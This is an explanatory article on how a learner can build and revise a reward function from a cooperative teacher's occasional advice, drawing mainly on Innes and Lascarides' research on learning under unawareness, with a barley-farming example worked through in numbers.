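# Learning a reward function from a teacher's occasional advice

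## What does it mean to learn a goal from a teacher's occasional advice?

A programmer usually defines an artificial learner's goal in advance by writing down what counts as success, and the learner then searches for behaviour that scores well. A learner can also start with an incomplete or mistaken goal and improve it as it acts, with help from a human teacher who watches, occasionally corrects the learner and answers its questions. Research on this kind of learning draws on reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and reward), robotics, and the part of linguistics that deals with what speakers mean.

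*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a barley farmer, who represents the artificial learner. Each season the farmer chooses a grain variety and an amount of fertiliser, and after several harvests has a good idea of what suits the climate. Then a crop comes up deformed and of poor quality, although the farmer made what seemed the best choices. A neighbour explains that the crop was infected by a fungus that spreads in high temperatures, and that fungicide would protect the next one. The farmer had never heard of fungus and did not know that applying fungicide was an option.

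This farmer's problem is called unawareness, which means lacking a concept or an action altogether, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty. A farmer who is uncertain about rain can give it a probability and revise that probability as the seasons pass. This farmer couldn't give fungus a probability, because its hypothesis space (the set of task descriptions it could consider) held no description with fungus in it. Innes and colleagues think it unlikely that more planting would have solved the problem, and they based their learning method on the kind of help the neighbour gave.

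### Rewards, policies and policy error

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how good it is. It is the learner's goal in numerical form. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Since the farmer cannot know in April what August will bring, it compares actions by their expected utility, the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

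EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | a, e) · R(s)

Here e is what the learner observes before acting, a is the action, s runs over the possible outcomes, and R(s) is the reward for outcome s. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, use this quantity to measure how much a learner still has to learn. Their policy error is the expected reward lost by following the learner's policy π instead of the best policy π*:

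PE(π) = Σₑ P(e) · [EU(π*(e) | e) − EU(π(e) | e)]

Suppose a good crop is worth 50, a spoiled crop is worth 10, and fungicide costs 5. Four seasons in ten are hot. The fungus spoils an unsprayed crop half the time in a hot season and never appears in a cool one. Spraying always works. In a hot season, not spraying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30, and spraying has an expected utility of 45. In a cool season, not spraying yields 50 and spraying yields 45. The best policy is to spray only in hot seasons, which earns 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 50 = 48 on average. A farmer that never sprays earns 42, so its policy error is 6. If the neighbour says only "you should have sprayed" and the farmer starts spraying every year, it earns 45 and its policy error falls to 3. A further remark about temperature would remove the remaining error.

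The farmer cannot compute any of these errors itself, because the formula uses the true probabilities and the true rewards.

The barley example is a one-step problem because the farmer acts, collects the reward, and begins the next season afresh. In a sequential problem, each action also changes the situation in which the learner acts next, as it would if spores survived the winter in the soil. The learner then has to value whole courses of action, usually by adding up their rewards after multiplying each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Advice is harder to use in a sequential problem because, after a bad harvest, "you should have sprayed" might refer to this spring or to one three years ago.

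### Why the teacher does not simply write the goal down

Instead of giving occasional advice, a teacher could provide a complete reward function at the start. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving to explain why this often fails. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could write such a function with confidence. They found that engineers tended to adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. As Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, somebody would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop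 signs.

The driving example shows the problem of setting weights, and the barley example adds the problem of listing the factors, since nobody can put a weight on a factor that is missing from the list. Innes and colleagues argue that in many tasks an expert cannot say everything they know in advance, and can only state what matters in reaction to a case. In a medical example from Innes and Lascarides, a learner prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The pharmacologist could hardly have listed the trait before its discovery. Even for a trait long known, pointing it out when such a patient arrives takes much less work than going through every trait that might ever matter.

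### What each form of input tells the learner, and what it costs

Advice is one of several ways a teacher can convey a goal. These ways differ in how much they reveal about the goal and in what the teacher has to do.

| Form of input | What it tells the learner | What it costs the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Every factor that matters and its weight, if the list is complete | All the work comes first, and the teacher must foresee every case |
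| Demonstration | One good way to do the task | The teacher must be able to do the task |
| Score | How good one attempt was, with no hint of what to do instead | The teacher must hold a scale steady across attempts |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts was better, but not by how much | One easy judgement, repeated many times |
| Correction | Something better than what the learner just did | The teacher must be watching and must know the better option |
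| Answer to a question | What the learner asked about, sometimes with a new concept | Little per answer, but the learner chooses the moment |

The most important correction in the barley work is better-action advice, in which the teacher says that another action would have been better than the one just taken. Unlike scores and comparisons, the teacher's answers can also enlarge the reward scope, the set of variables on which the reward depends. For example, when the farmer asks what else it cares about besides yield and protein, the teacher may reply "bad publicity".

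Most of these forms fit into one mathematical frame. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), treat each of them as a choice that the teacher makes from a set of options, so that the choice reveals something about the reward. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use that frame to ask how much. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. If Φ(x) stands for the feature totals of a course of action x, then every preference for x over y tells the learner that

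w · (Φ(x) − Φ(y)) ≥ 0

and rules out all the weights that break the inequality. A comparison supplies one such inequality. A demonstration supplies many, because it implicitly sets the teacher's choice against every alternative. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations therefore left the smallest range of possible weights in their test, and emergency stops (the teacher halts the learner and says nothing more) left the largest.

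The order changes with unlimited data. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons then leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stops. A comparison can rank any two courses of action, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only shows which course is best from a given starting point. For example, good drivers neither mount the curb nor run red lights, so watching them will never show which is worse.

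In one of their experiments, set in a small grid world with lava, randomly chosen stops taught the learner more than randomly chosen comparisons did, because the stops clustered just before the lava, while random pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. Occasional advice may therefore still be informative if the teacher gives it when something is about to go wrong. The result assumes a teacher who knows the true reward, and it is measured by the number of queries rather than the teacher's effort.

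Corrections have their own weakness, because the learner has to guess the reason for them. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026) study a simulated robot that builds toy trucks. When the teacher stops it from fitting a yellow part to a dump truck, the robot can't tell whether dump trucks may have no yellow parts, whether this one part must be red, or whether the rule covers all trucks. A sentence that states the rule removes this ambiguity. In their experiments, robots that could use such sentences learned from less data than robots that had only demonstrations, part names or case-by-case corrections.

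There is much less evidence on how much effort giving feedback takes people. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments and found that other forms matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally did best. But a program generated all the feedback, and Metz and colleagues concede that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. They also assumed, rather than tested, the common belief that comparing is easier than scoring.

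Studies with human participants give only a partial answer. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between forms of input. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot by hand as it moved a mug. Some got no hint about what to show it, some first watched its own attempt, and some heard it name the part of the task that it did not understand. Workload was low throughout, with a slight trend in favour of watching the attempt first. The task had no time pressure, so the results are weak evidence about a busy farmer or pharmacologist.

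### From the advice taker to interactive task learning

The idea of instructing a machine by telling it things is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. McCarthy had presented the paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to an MIT progress report he wrote with Minsky. He hoped that a person who knew little about the program's inner workings could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it". He contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust the weights of factors that its programmer had anticipated but could not discover a new principle of play. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told a thing before it can be capable of learning it, and the barley farmer faces recognisably the same problem.

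Abbeel and Ng took a different approach in 2004, called apprenticeship learning. Their learner watches demonstrations, then looks for feature weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy it has found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible. The result performs about as well as the teacher under the teacher's own unknown reward function, even though the learner may never recover that function. Paul Christiano points out in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that such a learner never surpasses its teacher and copies every quirk that its features can measure. The list of features is also fixed from the start, so no demonstration could add a new one, such as fungus.

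Interactive task learning, a research programme that John Laird and colleagues described in 2017, studies learners that must acquire the concepts that define their task. Innes and Lascarides place their work in this programme. They want a teacher who mostly lets the learner work alone and interjects only when the learner asks or is doing badly enough.

### The cooperative teacher and three departures

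The farmer is right to believe its neighbour, because Innes and colleagues assume a cooperative teacher, whose advice is always sincere, competent and relevant. A sincere teacher says what they believe, a competent one believes what is true, and a relevant one says what bears on the learner's current task. Assistance games, which are models in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows, start from a similar assumption of cooperation.

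A teacher can be cooperative in this sense without telling the learner everything. Innes and Lascarides follow the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives just enough information for the purpose at hand. A neighbour who mentions fungus, for example, has not ruled out insects. The learner can also misunderstand a cooperative teacher, as the farmer that sprays in cool years shows. But cooperation lets the learner treat what it hears as settled. In the 2018 method, the learner adds the variables that the teacher names and never removes one, which is safe only if the teacher never names a wrong one. Innes and colleagues acknowledge that a human teacher might make mistakes, and leave this to future work.

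A fallible teacher means to help but makes mistakes of fact, timing or omission. The neighbour misreads drought damage as fungus one year, or remembers the fungicide a week too late. Repeating a question helps correct errors of fact if the errors are independent. If each of nine verdicts on the same question has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. Metz and colleagues simulate similar mistakes by adding random noise to the reward on which the feedback is based, and note that real people's feedback may also contain biases.

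More advice from a consistently biased teacher does not correct the bias. A neighbour who sincerely blames fungus for every poor crop will keep giving the same wrong verdict, and a learner that counts verdicts will only grow more confident in it. To notice the error, the learner needs other evidence, such as its own harvests, or some idea of which way the neighbour is biased.

A strategic teacher chooses what to say for its effect on the learner, whether or not it is true. Suppose the neighbour sells fungicide. They might invent an outbreak, but they might also report only real outbreaks and never mention that cool seasons are safe. Checking each remark would then find nothing false, but the farmer would still spray every year, with a policy error of 3.

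## How can advice reveal things the learner did not know mattered?

A learner that has never heard of fungus needs a model of its task that can grow while it learns. Innes and colleagues use a decision network, which is a diagram with a node for each factor in the task and an arrow wherever one factor directly influences another. It has five parts:

- action variables, whose values the learner chooses
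- chance variables, some of which the learner can observe before it acts (such as soil type), while others are outcomes of its action (such as yield)
- arrows between the variables, which may not form a loop
- a table for each chance variable, with the probability of each value for every combination of values of the variables that point to it
- a reward function, which depends only on the chance variables in the reward scope

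The tables supply the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, and the reward function supplies the rewards, so a learner with the right network can calculate the best policy. An explicit network also makes some advice easy to use. If the teacher says that temperature affects weeds, the learner adds an arrow from temperature to weeds. Adjusting a neural network's weights to respect such a statement was an unsolved problem in 2018, according to Innes and colleagues.

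### What the learner lacks at the start

Innes and colleagues wrote out a full decision network for the barley task, and a much smaller one for the learner to start with.

| Part of the network | True barley task | What the learner starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Grain variety, fertiliser, harrowing, fungicide, pesticide | Grain variety, fertiliser |
| Observable before acting | Soil type, precipitation, temperature, insect prevalence, local concern | Soil type, precipitation |
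| Outcomes | Nitrogen, gross crops, yield, protein, fungus, weeds, infestation, bad publicity | Nitrogen, gross crops, yield, protein |
| Reward scope | Yield, protein, fungus, bad publicity | Yield, protein |

The learner starts with eight of the eighteen variables and only some of the arrows between those eight. For example, grain variety has no effect on how much grows in its model. The model also leaves out fungus and bad publicity, the two factors that affect the reward most. Under the true reward function, fungus subtracts 10 and bad publicity subtracts 20, while high yield and high protein add 5 each. Pesticide is missing too. It cuts the chance of an infestation from 50% to 5% when insects are common, but causes bad publicity half the time when local concern is high.

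The method allows the learner's starting vocabulary to be incomplete, but every variable in it must belong to the true task, and every variable in the starting reward scope must affect the reward. The learner can then add variables without ever having to remove one. It may still be wrong about the arrows, the probabilities and the values of the reward function, which it revises as evidence arrives. A farmer who initially believed that the phase of the moon matters would break this assumption. Because the method requires every variable to influence the reward somehow, the farmer would have to give the moon some effect and could never discard it.

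Innes and colleagues also assume that once the learner has heard of a variable, it can observe that variable in every later season, although it can't observe it in past ones. The learner never performs an action it is unaware of, however, so when it first hears of fungicide, it can infer that it has never applied any. They admit that this won't always hold, since someone may lean on a button without knowing the button exists.

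In practice, hearing a new word doesn't enable a learner to recognise what the word refers to, a problem the barley learner does not face. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that has to put "the two granny smith apples" in a basket without knowing what a granny smith is. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that any given object is one, and it can ask the teacher to show it an example. It also draws inferences from what the teacher says. The instruction implies that exactly two objects fit the description, and if the teacher objects that the apple in the robot's gripper is a golden delicious, then that apple is not a granny smith. The robot's goal comes from the instruction instead of a numerical reward.

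### When the teacher speaks

The teacher knows the true network but not the learner's. They answer every question, but volunteer advice only when several conditions all hold. More than a set number of steps, μ, must have passed since the last advice. The share of the learner's actions since then that were worse than the best available must also exceed the teacher's tolerance, β. With the default settings of μ = 50 and β = 0.9, the teacher is very patient and does not volunteer advice until the learner has acted for more than 50 seasons and chosen badly in more than nine out of ten of them.

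The share of poor actions is a crude measure because it counts trivial and ruinous mistakes equally. In the earlier barley calculation, a farmer who sprays every year is wrong in the six cool seasons out of ten and loses 3 a season on average. A farmer who never sprays is wrong in the four hot seasons but loses 6 a season on average. With β = 0.5, the teacher would correct the farmer who always sprays but not the one who never sprays, who loses twice as much.

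Innes and Lascarides fixed this in their 2019 paper on one-step tasks. Their teacher speaks when the average expected reward lost since the last advice, at time t′, exceeds the tolerance:

1/(t − t′) · Σᵢ [EU(π*(eᵢ) | eᵢ) − EU(aᵢ | eᵢ)] > β

Here eᵢ is everything observable in season i, including variables the learner does not know about, and aᵢ is the action the learner took. With β = 4, this teacher would correct only the farmer who never sprays.

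Two more conditions apply in both versions. The teacher must know of an action with a higher expected utility than the one the learner took, and the learner's reward must be no higher than the expected utility of its action. Suppose a farmer leaves a crop unsprayed in a hot season, which has an expected utility of 30. If the crop spoils and earns 10, the teacher may give advice. If the crop survives by luck and earns 50, the teacher does not point out the mistake.

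The 2018 method also limits each message to one term that the learner might not know, and the teacher must say whether that term refers to an action, an outcome or something observable beforehand. The teacher assumes the learner knows a term if either of them has already used it, or if it refers to an action the learner has performed.

Innes and colleagues give two reasons for the limit. They want to imitate the piecemeal way people teach, and they need to keep the computation manageable. The number of possible causal diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 diagrams without loops, and five allow 29,281. A message with several new terms would force the learner to place them all at once. The 2019 version applies a similar rule to actions, with the teacher recommending the improvement that needs the fewest new action variables.

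### What "in the last step" leaves open

The limit on new terms makes it hard for the teacher to give advice that is both short and true. Suppose the learner has never heard of fungicide or temperature and has just lost a crop in a hot season. A full correction, such as "when the temperature is high, it is better to apply fungicide", contains two new terms. The teacher could leave out the temperature, but then the statement might be false. If only one season in ten is hot, the earlier barley numbers make spraying worth 45 and not spraying worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 on average. "It is better to apply fungicide" would therefore be false as a general rule, although it was true this year.

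The teacher avoids both problems with a deliberately ambiguous phrase, saying that *in the last step*, one action would have been better than another. By this, the teacher means the complete situation, including the temperature, but the learner can only interpret the phrase using the variables it knows.

Some conclusions follow from this advice whatever the learner discovers later. The recommended action a′ exists and is relevant to the task. There is also some state s that matches a′ and what the learner observed, e, and that is worth more than the reward r it just received:

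R(s) > r for at least one state s that fits a′ and e

This follows from the conditions under which the teacher speaks. The action the learner took has an expected utility of at least r, and a′ has a higher one. Expected utility is an average of rewards, so at least one of the possible rewards for a′ must be above r. The conclusion wouldn't follow if the teacher also gave advice after lucky harvests. A farmer who earned 50 from an unsprayed crop in a hot season, and was then told to spray, could not infer that spraying might earn more than 50, because it never does.

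The default interpretation goes further. The learner provisionally assumes that a′ is better than its own action a in every situation that looks the same to it:

EU(a′ | e) > EU(a | e), where e contains only the variables the learner knows

A learner can draw a false conclusion from true advice. In an example from Innes and colleagues, the learner knows about soil type and precipitation, and the teacher tells it that applying pesticide without fertiliser would have been better. By default, the learner assumes this is true whenever the soil and precipitation are the same as they were this year. But the advice may be right only when insects are also common and local concern is low.

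The 2018 learner uses default interpretations only to check pieces of advice against one another. The learner of Innes and Lascarides can also act on them by taking the recommended action whenever the situation looks the same, even if its own data support a different action. This lets it benefit from advice immediately, but if it misunderstands the advice, it will repeat the mistake until something reveals it.

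### How two conflicting corrections reveal a missing variable

Another correction can expose the misunderstanding. Suppose the learner now knows about fungicide but can't observe anything that distinguishes one season from another. After a hot season in which it did not spray, the teacher says that spraying would have been better. The learner starts spraying every year. After a cool season, the teacher says that not spraying would have been better. The default interpretations of these two remarks contradict each other:

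EU(spray) > EU(don't spray)

EU(don't spray) > EU(spray)

The learner assumes that its teacher is cooperative, so it takes both remarks as true and concludes that its own interpretation is wrong and that the two seasons differed in some way it can't observe. A learner that doubted its teacher might instead conclude that one of the remarks was a mistake. This learner asks what differed between the two seasons before it acted, and the teacher answers that the temperature did. The learner can now learn to spray only in hot seasons.

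Asking the teacher about a missing variable, instead of guessing it, keeps the learner's vocabulary free of errors. A learner that guesses might be wrong and have to withdraw the variable later, or it might invent a variable and then fail to notice that the teacher's word "temperature" refers to the same thing.

Once the learner hears about temperature, it gives up its default interpretations of earlier advice, because it can't observe how hot those seasons were. It keeps the conclusions that hold regardless of temperature, such as that fungicide exists. The 2018 learner also stops comparing new advice with advice from before the discovery.

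This can slow learning when the two seasons differed in several ways, because the teacher names only one difference, picked at random. If insects were also more common in the hot season, the teacher might truthfully name insects, which would not explain why spraying against fungus was right in one season and wrong in the other. The learner would then need two new conflicting corrections before it could ask again.

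### How the learner builds its reward function

The learner keeps a growing list of facts that must be true of the task, and every new version of its network has to satisfy the whole list. Many networks will, because the learner could always add another variable to one that already fits. Innes and colleagues therefore have the learner prefer the simplest network that fits the evidence, and change it as little as possible when new evidence arrives. The learner updates the vocabulary and reward scope first, then the reward function, then the arrows and probabilities, and returns to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

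Two kinds of fact constrain the reward function. Each season gives an equality, because the learner sees what happened and how much reward it received. Each piece of better-action advice gives an inequality, because some outcome must be worth more than the reward just received. The learner passes these facts to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The solver assigns each fact to a particular combination of values in the reward scope. If a combination has only an inequality, the learner sets its reward to the observed reward plus 0.1. It uses 0 for combinations with neither kind of fact.

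As an example with invented numbers, suppose yield and protein can each be high or low, so the reward function starts with four entries.

In season 1, yield and protein are both low, and the reward is 12. The teacher says that applying fertiliser would have been better in the last step. The learner now knows that R(low, low) = 12 and that some outcome is worth more than 12. The solver might choose high yield with low protein as this better outcome, and the learner would then give it a value of 12.1. The other two entries stay at 0.

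**Season 2.** Yield and protein are both high, and the reward is 40. The learner sets R(high, high) = 40.

In season 3, yield and protein are both high again, but the reward is 25. No function of yield and protein alone can return both 40 and 25 for the same harvest, so the solver finds no solution. The learner asks, "Other than high yield and high protein, what else do I care about?" The teacher knows local newspapers criticised the farm in season 3 but not in season 2, and answers "bad publicity". The reward function now has eight entries.

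The learner can't tell from the answer which reward goes with bad publicity. It could not observe publicity in season 2 or season 3, so the harvest worth 40 might have been the one with bad publicity. A person would guess correctly from the word "bad", but in the method's formal language the teacher states only that the variable exists, that it is an outcome, and that the reward depends on it, so the solver may match the rewards to good and bad publicity either way.

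**Season 4.** Yield and protein are both high, there is no bad publicity, and the reward is 40. The 25 from season 3 must therefore be associated with bad publicity.

| Yield | Protein | Bad publicity | Reward | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | No | 40 | Observed in season 4 |
| High | High | Yes | 25 | Season 3, since no other entry fits |
| Low | Low | No | 12 | Season 1, if the solver assumes there was no bad publicity |
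| High | Low | No | 12.1 | The advice after season 1, if the solver keeps its earlier choice |
| The four other combinations | | | 0 | Default |

The value of 12.1 for high yield with low protein could easily change. By season 4, the learner knows of an outcome worth 40, which also satisfies the condition that something is worth more than 12. If the solver uses that outcome instead, the value of high yield with low protein goes back to 0.

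The learner assigns a reward of 0 to outcomes it knows nothing about. Innes and colleagues describe this as defaulting to indifference, because the learner has no preference among those outcomes. But all the observed rewards in this example are positive, so the learner ranks every unexplored outcome below its worst harvest so far. In Innes and colleagues' barley network, rewards run from −20 to 20, so 0 lies in the middle. The learner relies on advice and its own experiments to find out that an unexplored outcome is good. By default, it chooses three actions in ten at random.

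The question in season 3 also depends on the assumption that the reward is an exact function of the outcome. If rewards varied slightly at random, a harvest worth 40 one year and 39.5 the next would make the learner look for a missing factor, and there might not be one for the teacher to name.

The learner asks about a missing factor even if it already knows of a variable that could explain the difference. If nitrogen had also differed between seasons 2 and 3, for example, the learner would still have asked instead of concluding that it cares about nitrogen. The teacher's answer includes any reward variables that the learner is known to have heard of, plus at most one new one. The teacher gives priority to a new variable that differed between the two harvests. The answer may be incomplete. In the barley task, "bad publicity" leaves out fungus, and the learner can't ask again until it finds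 another reward it can't explain.

The learner in this method sees a numerical reward after every trial. Without those numbers, it would have had no reason to ask anything in season 3. Better-action advice sometimes gives it a lower bound on a reward, but the teacher mainly teaches it *what the reward depends on*. It uses the numerical rewards to learn how much each factor matters. A learner that never observes its reward needs a different method.

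### How old beliefs survive a new variable

The learner must also place a new variable in the causal diagram. Some of the tests by Innes and colleagues use 21 variables, which gives each variable about a million possible sets of direct causes. The learner keeps this manageable by excluding any set less than a thousandth as probable as the best one, along with larger sets built from it.

Sometimes a variable has no effect in any of the remaining diagrams. The learner then asks, for example, "What does the temperature affect?", and the teacher might answer "the risk of weeds". From then on, the learner rules out every diagram in which temperature has no direct effect on weeds. It searches for the most probable combination of arrows that contains no loops, agrees with everything the teacher has said, and connects every variable to the reward.

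The learner could start again from nothing each time it hears of a new variable, but it would lose everything it had learned about the others. Innes and colleagues instead turn its old conclusions into its new starting assumptions. Suppose that before hearing of fungus, the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to the idea that yield depends directly on gross crops alone, and 0.2 to the idea that it depends on gross crops and nitrogen. It moves a tenth of each probability to the same idea with fungus added:

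| Direct causes of yield | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gross crops | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gross crops, nitrogen | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gross crops, fungus | – | 0.08 |
| Gross crops, nitrogen, fungus | – | 0.02 |

A reward based on gross crops alone remains four times as probable as one based on gross crops and nitrogen, whether or not fungus is involved. The learner initially assigns a low probability to fungus affecting yield, but later harvests can change that.

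The probability tables are harder to preserve because the learner's records of past harvests have no entry for fungus. The learner could estimate the missing entries, but it would have to go through all the old data repeatedly. It could instead use the old records only for diagrams without fungus, but comparing diagrams on different amounts of data tends to favour those tested on less.

Innes and colleagues have the learner replace the old records with just 20 imaginary harvests that reflect what it believed. Suppose it believed that 45% of harvests combine a large crop with a high yield, and that 15% combine a large crop with a low yield. These become 9 and 3 imaginary harvests, so it still expects a high yield from 9/12, or 75%, of large crops. If only 6 of the next 12 large crops have a high yield, its estimate falls to (9 + 6)/(12 + 12), or 62.5%. Without the imaginary harvests, it would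 estimate 50%. Using more of them would make the old beliefs last longer, which helps if those beliefs were accurate but slows learning if they were not.

In the 2018 method, this protection doesn't cover tables that include the new variable. If the learner considers whether yield depends on fungus, it starts that table at even odds. Innes and Lascarides improved on this in their one-step paper by copying the old estimate to each value of the new variable, so the learner initially expects the same yield with or without fungus. They also keep all the old records when the new variable is an action, since the learner can add to each record that it didn't take that action.

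### From single harvests to sequences of actions

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extend the method to sequential tasks. The learner now has a separate network for each action, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current one. It values an action by adding the present reward to the discounted value of what follows:

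Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from s′ onwards. When the teacher says that another action would have been better in the last step, they now mean that it has a higher Q, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The correction always refers to the latest action, because the teacher says "in the last step", but the situation is still ambiguous, as it was in the one-step method.

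In one test task, a robot must buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The task has six variables and four actions, but the robot starts out knowing only one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. An episode ends when the owner has coffee, so it could go on forever if the robot can only move. The teacher therefore also gives advice when an episode lasts too long, which in these tests means more than 50 steps. The minimum interval between pieces of advice still applies.

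Conflicting corrections work as before. Suppose the teacher says once that fetching the umbrella would have been better than setting off, and another time says the opposite. If both occasions look the same to the robot, it asks the teacher what was different and may learn that rain matters.

In the other test task, the learner runs a small factory that shapes, paints and connects two parts. It earns more when the quality of the product matches what the customer ordered, and bolting the parts together gives higher quality than gluing them. But at first the learner believes that only connecting the parts matters. Eventually it connects them on two occasions and receives different rewards, which its reward function can't explain. It then asks what else the reward depends on, just as the barley farmer does.

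The sequential learner preserves its old beliefs in much the same way. It gives each new action its own network and leaves the other networks unchanged. When it learns of a new variable, it also keeps its estimates of each state's value, assuming the variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

In the sequential method, the learner stores the reward function a little differently, as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in a number. When the learner hears of a new reward variable, it can add a test for that variable. Any past state in which it could not observe the variable counts as a "no". In the barley example, a test for bad publicity would at first put both the 40 and the 25 under "no", and the learner would need data from later seasons to separate them.

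Better-action advice also gives the sequential learner less information about individual rewards. The learner can conclude that, in some state that looks like the current one, the recommended action leads to a higher total reward over time. That total might come from one large reward or many small ones, at any later point, so the advice no longer sets a lower bound on the reward for a particular outcome. The learner takes all the numbers in its reward function from the rewards it observes.

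## How much advice is needed, and what has been proved and measured?

The learner discovers fungus and temperature only if its teacher speaks often enough, and the teacher volunteers advice only while the learner is doing badly. For one-step tasks, Innes and Lascarides proved that such a teacher says enough, up to a limit set by the teacher's tolerance β. As the number of seasons t grows without end, the learner's policy error settles at a value c that is no higher than β:

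PE(πₜ) → c, where c ≤ β

The theorem has four conditions:

- The teacher is cooperative and never wrong.
- The learner's starting vocabulary may be incomplete but contains nothing false.
- The learner never stops trying random actions now and then.
- The learner considers every possible set of direct causes for each variable, however improbable.

The last condition is impractical for large tasks. With 36 variables, each has about 34 billion possible sets of direct causes. Innes and Lascarides tested learners that discarded improbable sets, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those learners.

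The proof rules out the ways a learner's losses could stay above β indefinitely. If the learner lacks an action it needs, its losses stay above β until the teacher recommends that action. If it lacks a variable, the teacher's corrections eventually conflict or the learner's random actions produce rewards it can't reconcile, and either one prompts a question.

Innes and Lascarides proved a similar theorem for sequential tasks, with two further conditions. The best policy must always reach an end state eventually. For every variable, there must also be two states that differ only in that variable and have different best actions. Neither theorem limits how many seasons or remarks a learner might need.

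The guarantee stops at β because a satisfied teacher stops giving corrections. In the barley example with β = 4, the neighbour corrects a farmer who never sprays, but says nothing more once the farmer sprays every year. The neighbour never corrects the farmer after a cool season, so no two corrections conflict, and the farmer never asks the question that would have revealed that temperature matters. The farmer's policy error can stay at 3 forever without contradicting the theorem.

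Policy error is also an average. A mistake that reduces reward by 100 but happens only once in a thousand seasons adds just 0.1 to that average, so a guarantee with β = 0.5 allows the learner to keep making it.

### What the simulations measured

The evidence for the 2018 method is experimental. Innes and colleagues generated ten random decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables: seven actions, seven things to observe beforehand and seven outcomes. The reward depended on five of the variables and ranged from 0 to 50. The learner started with one action and one outcome. It then received 3,000 pieces of evidence, each either a trial or a message from the teacher. Innes and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs.

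They reported the final policy error for the problem on which their learner did best and the one on which it did worst:

| Learner | Easiest problem | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Standard learner | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Standard learner with a less tolerant teacher | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Abandons its old beliefs when it hears of a new variable | 0.78 | 1.44 |
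| Ignores new concepts | 1.85 | 3.05 |

The standard learner ended far closer to the best policy than the learner that ignored new concepts. It hadn't caught up with a learner that knew every variable from the start, but that learner often took three to eight times as long to run because it had to consider so many possible causes at once. Total reward differed much less between the standard learner and the one that ignored new concepts. On the easiest problem, they collected 70,043 and 69,541 respectively over the whole run, a difference of less than 1%. Most of the benefit of learning new concepts would therefore come after the 3,000 steps.

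The less tolerant teacher was willing to speak at almost every mistake and sent up to 15 times as many messages as the standard one. But on the easiest problem, its learner ended with a higher policy error and collected about 30% less reward, only 48,726. (On the hardest problem, the difference in policy error could easily be chance.) Innes and colleagues attribute the loss partly to a rule of the experiment that every message uses up a trial, so the learner loses both the reward from that trial and the chance to learn from it.

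A rough calculation suggests that this rule could explain nearly all of the lost reward. The standard teacher must wait more than 50 steps between pieces of unasked advice, so it can volunteer at most 58 in a run. Fifteen times that number is 870, or 29% of the 3,000 steps. In the barley story, the rule amounts to losing a harvest every time the neighbour speaks. A real neighbour would spend a few minutes giving advice, and the farmer would lose almost nothing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that frequent advice harms a learner, and it doesn't measure the teacher's effort. Even under this rule, frequent advice made the learner's policy improve faster early on.

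Results on the hand-built barley task were similar. The learner that ignored new concepts soon stopped improving, while the standard learner came close to the best policy. In one run described by Innes and colleagues, the standard learner never encountered the concepts of weeds or infestation, and compensated by adding an arrow directly from the prevalence of insects to the yield.

In their 2019 experiments, Innes and Lascarides tested one-step problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables, over 5,000 trials and 100 runs. The teacher's messages did not use up trials. Learners did better with less tolerant teachers. On the largest problem, the learner reached the best policy when the teacher's tolerance was 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.1, it learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, because the teacher never revealed the last few actions, each of which would have added only a little reward.

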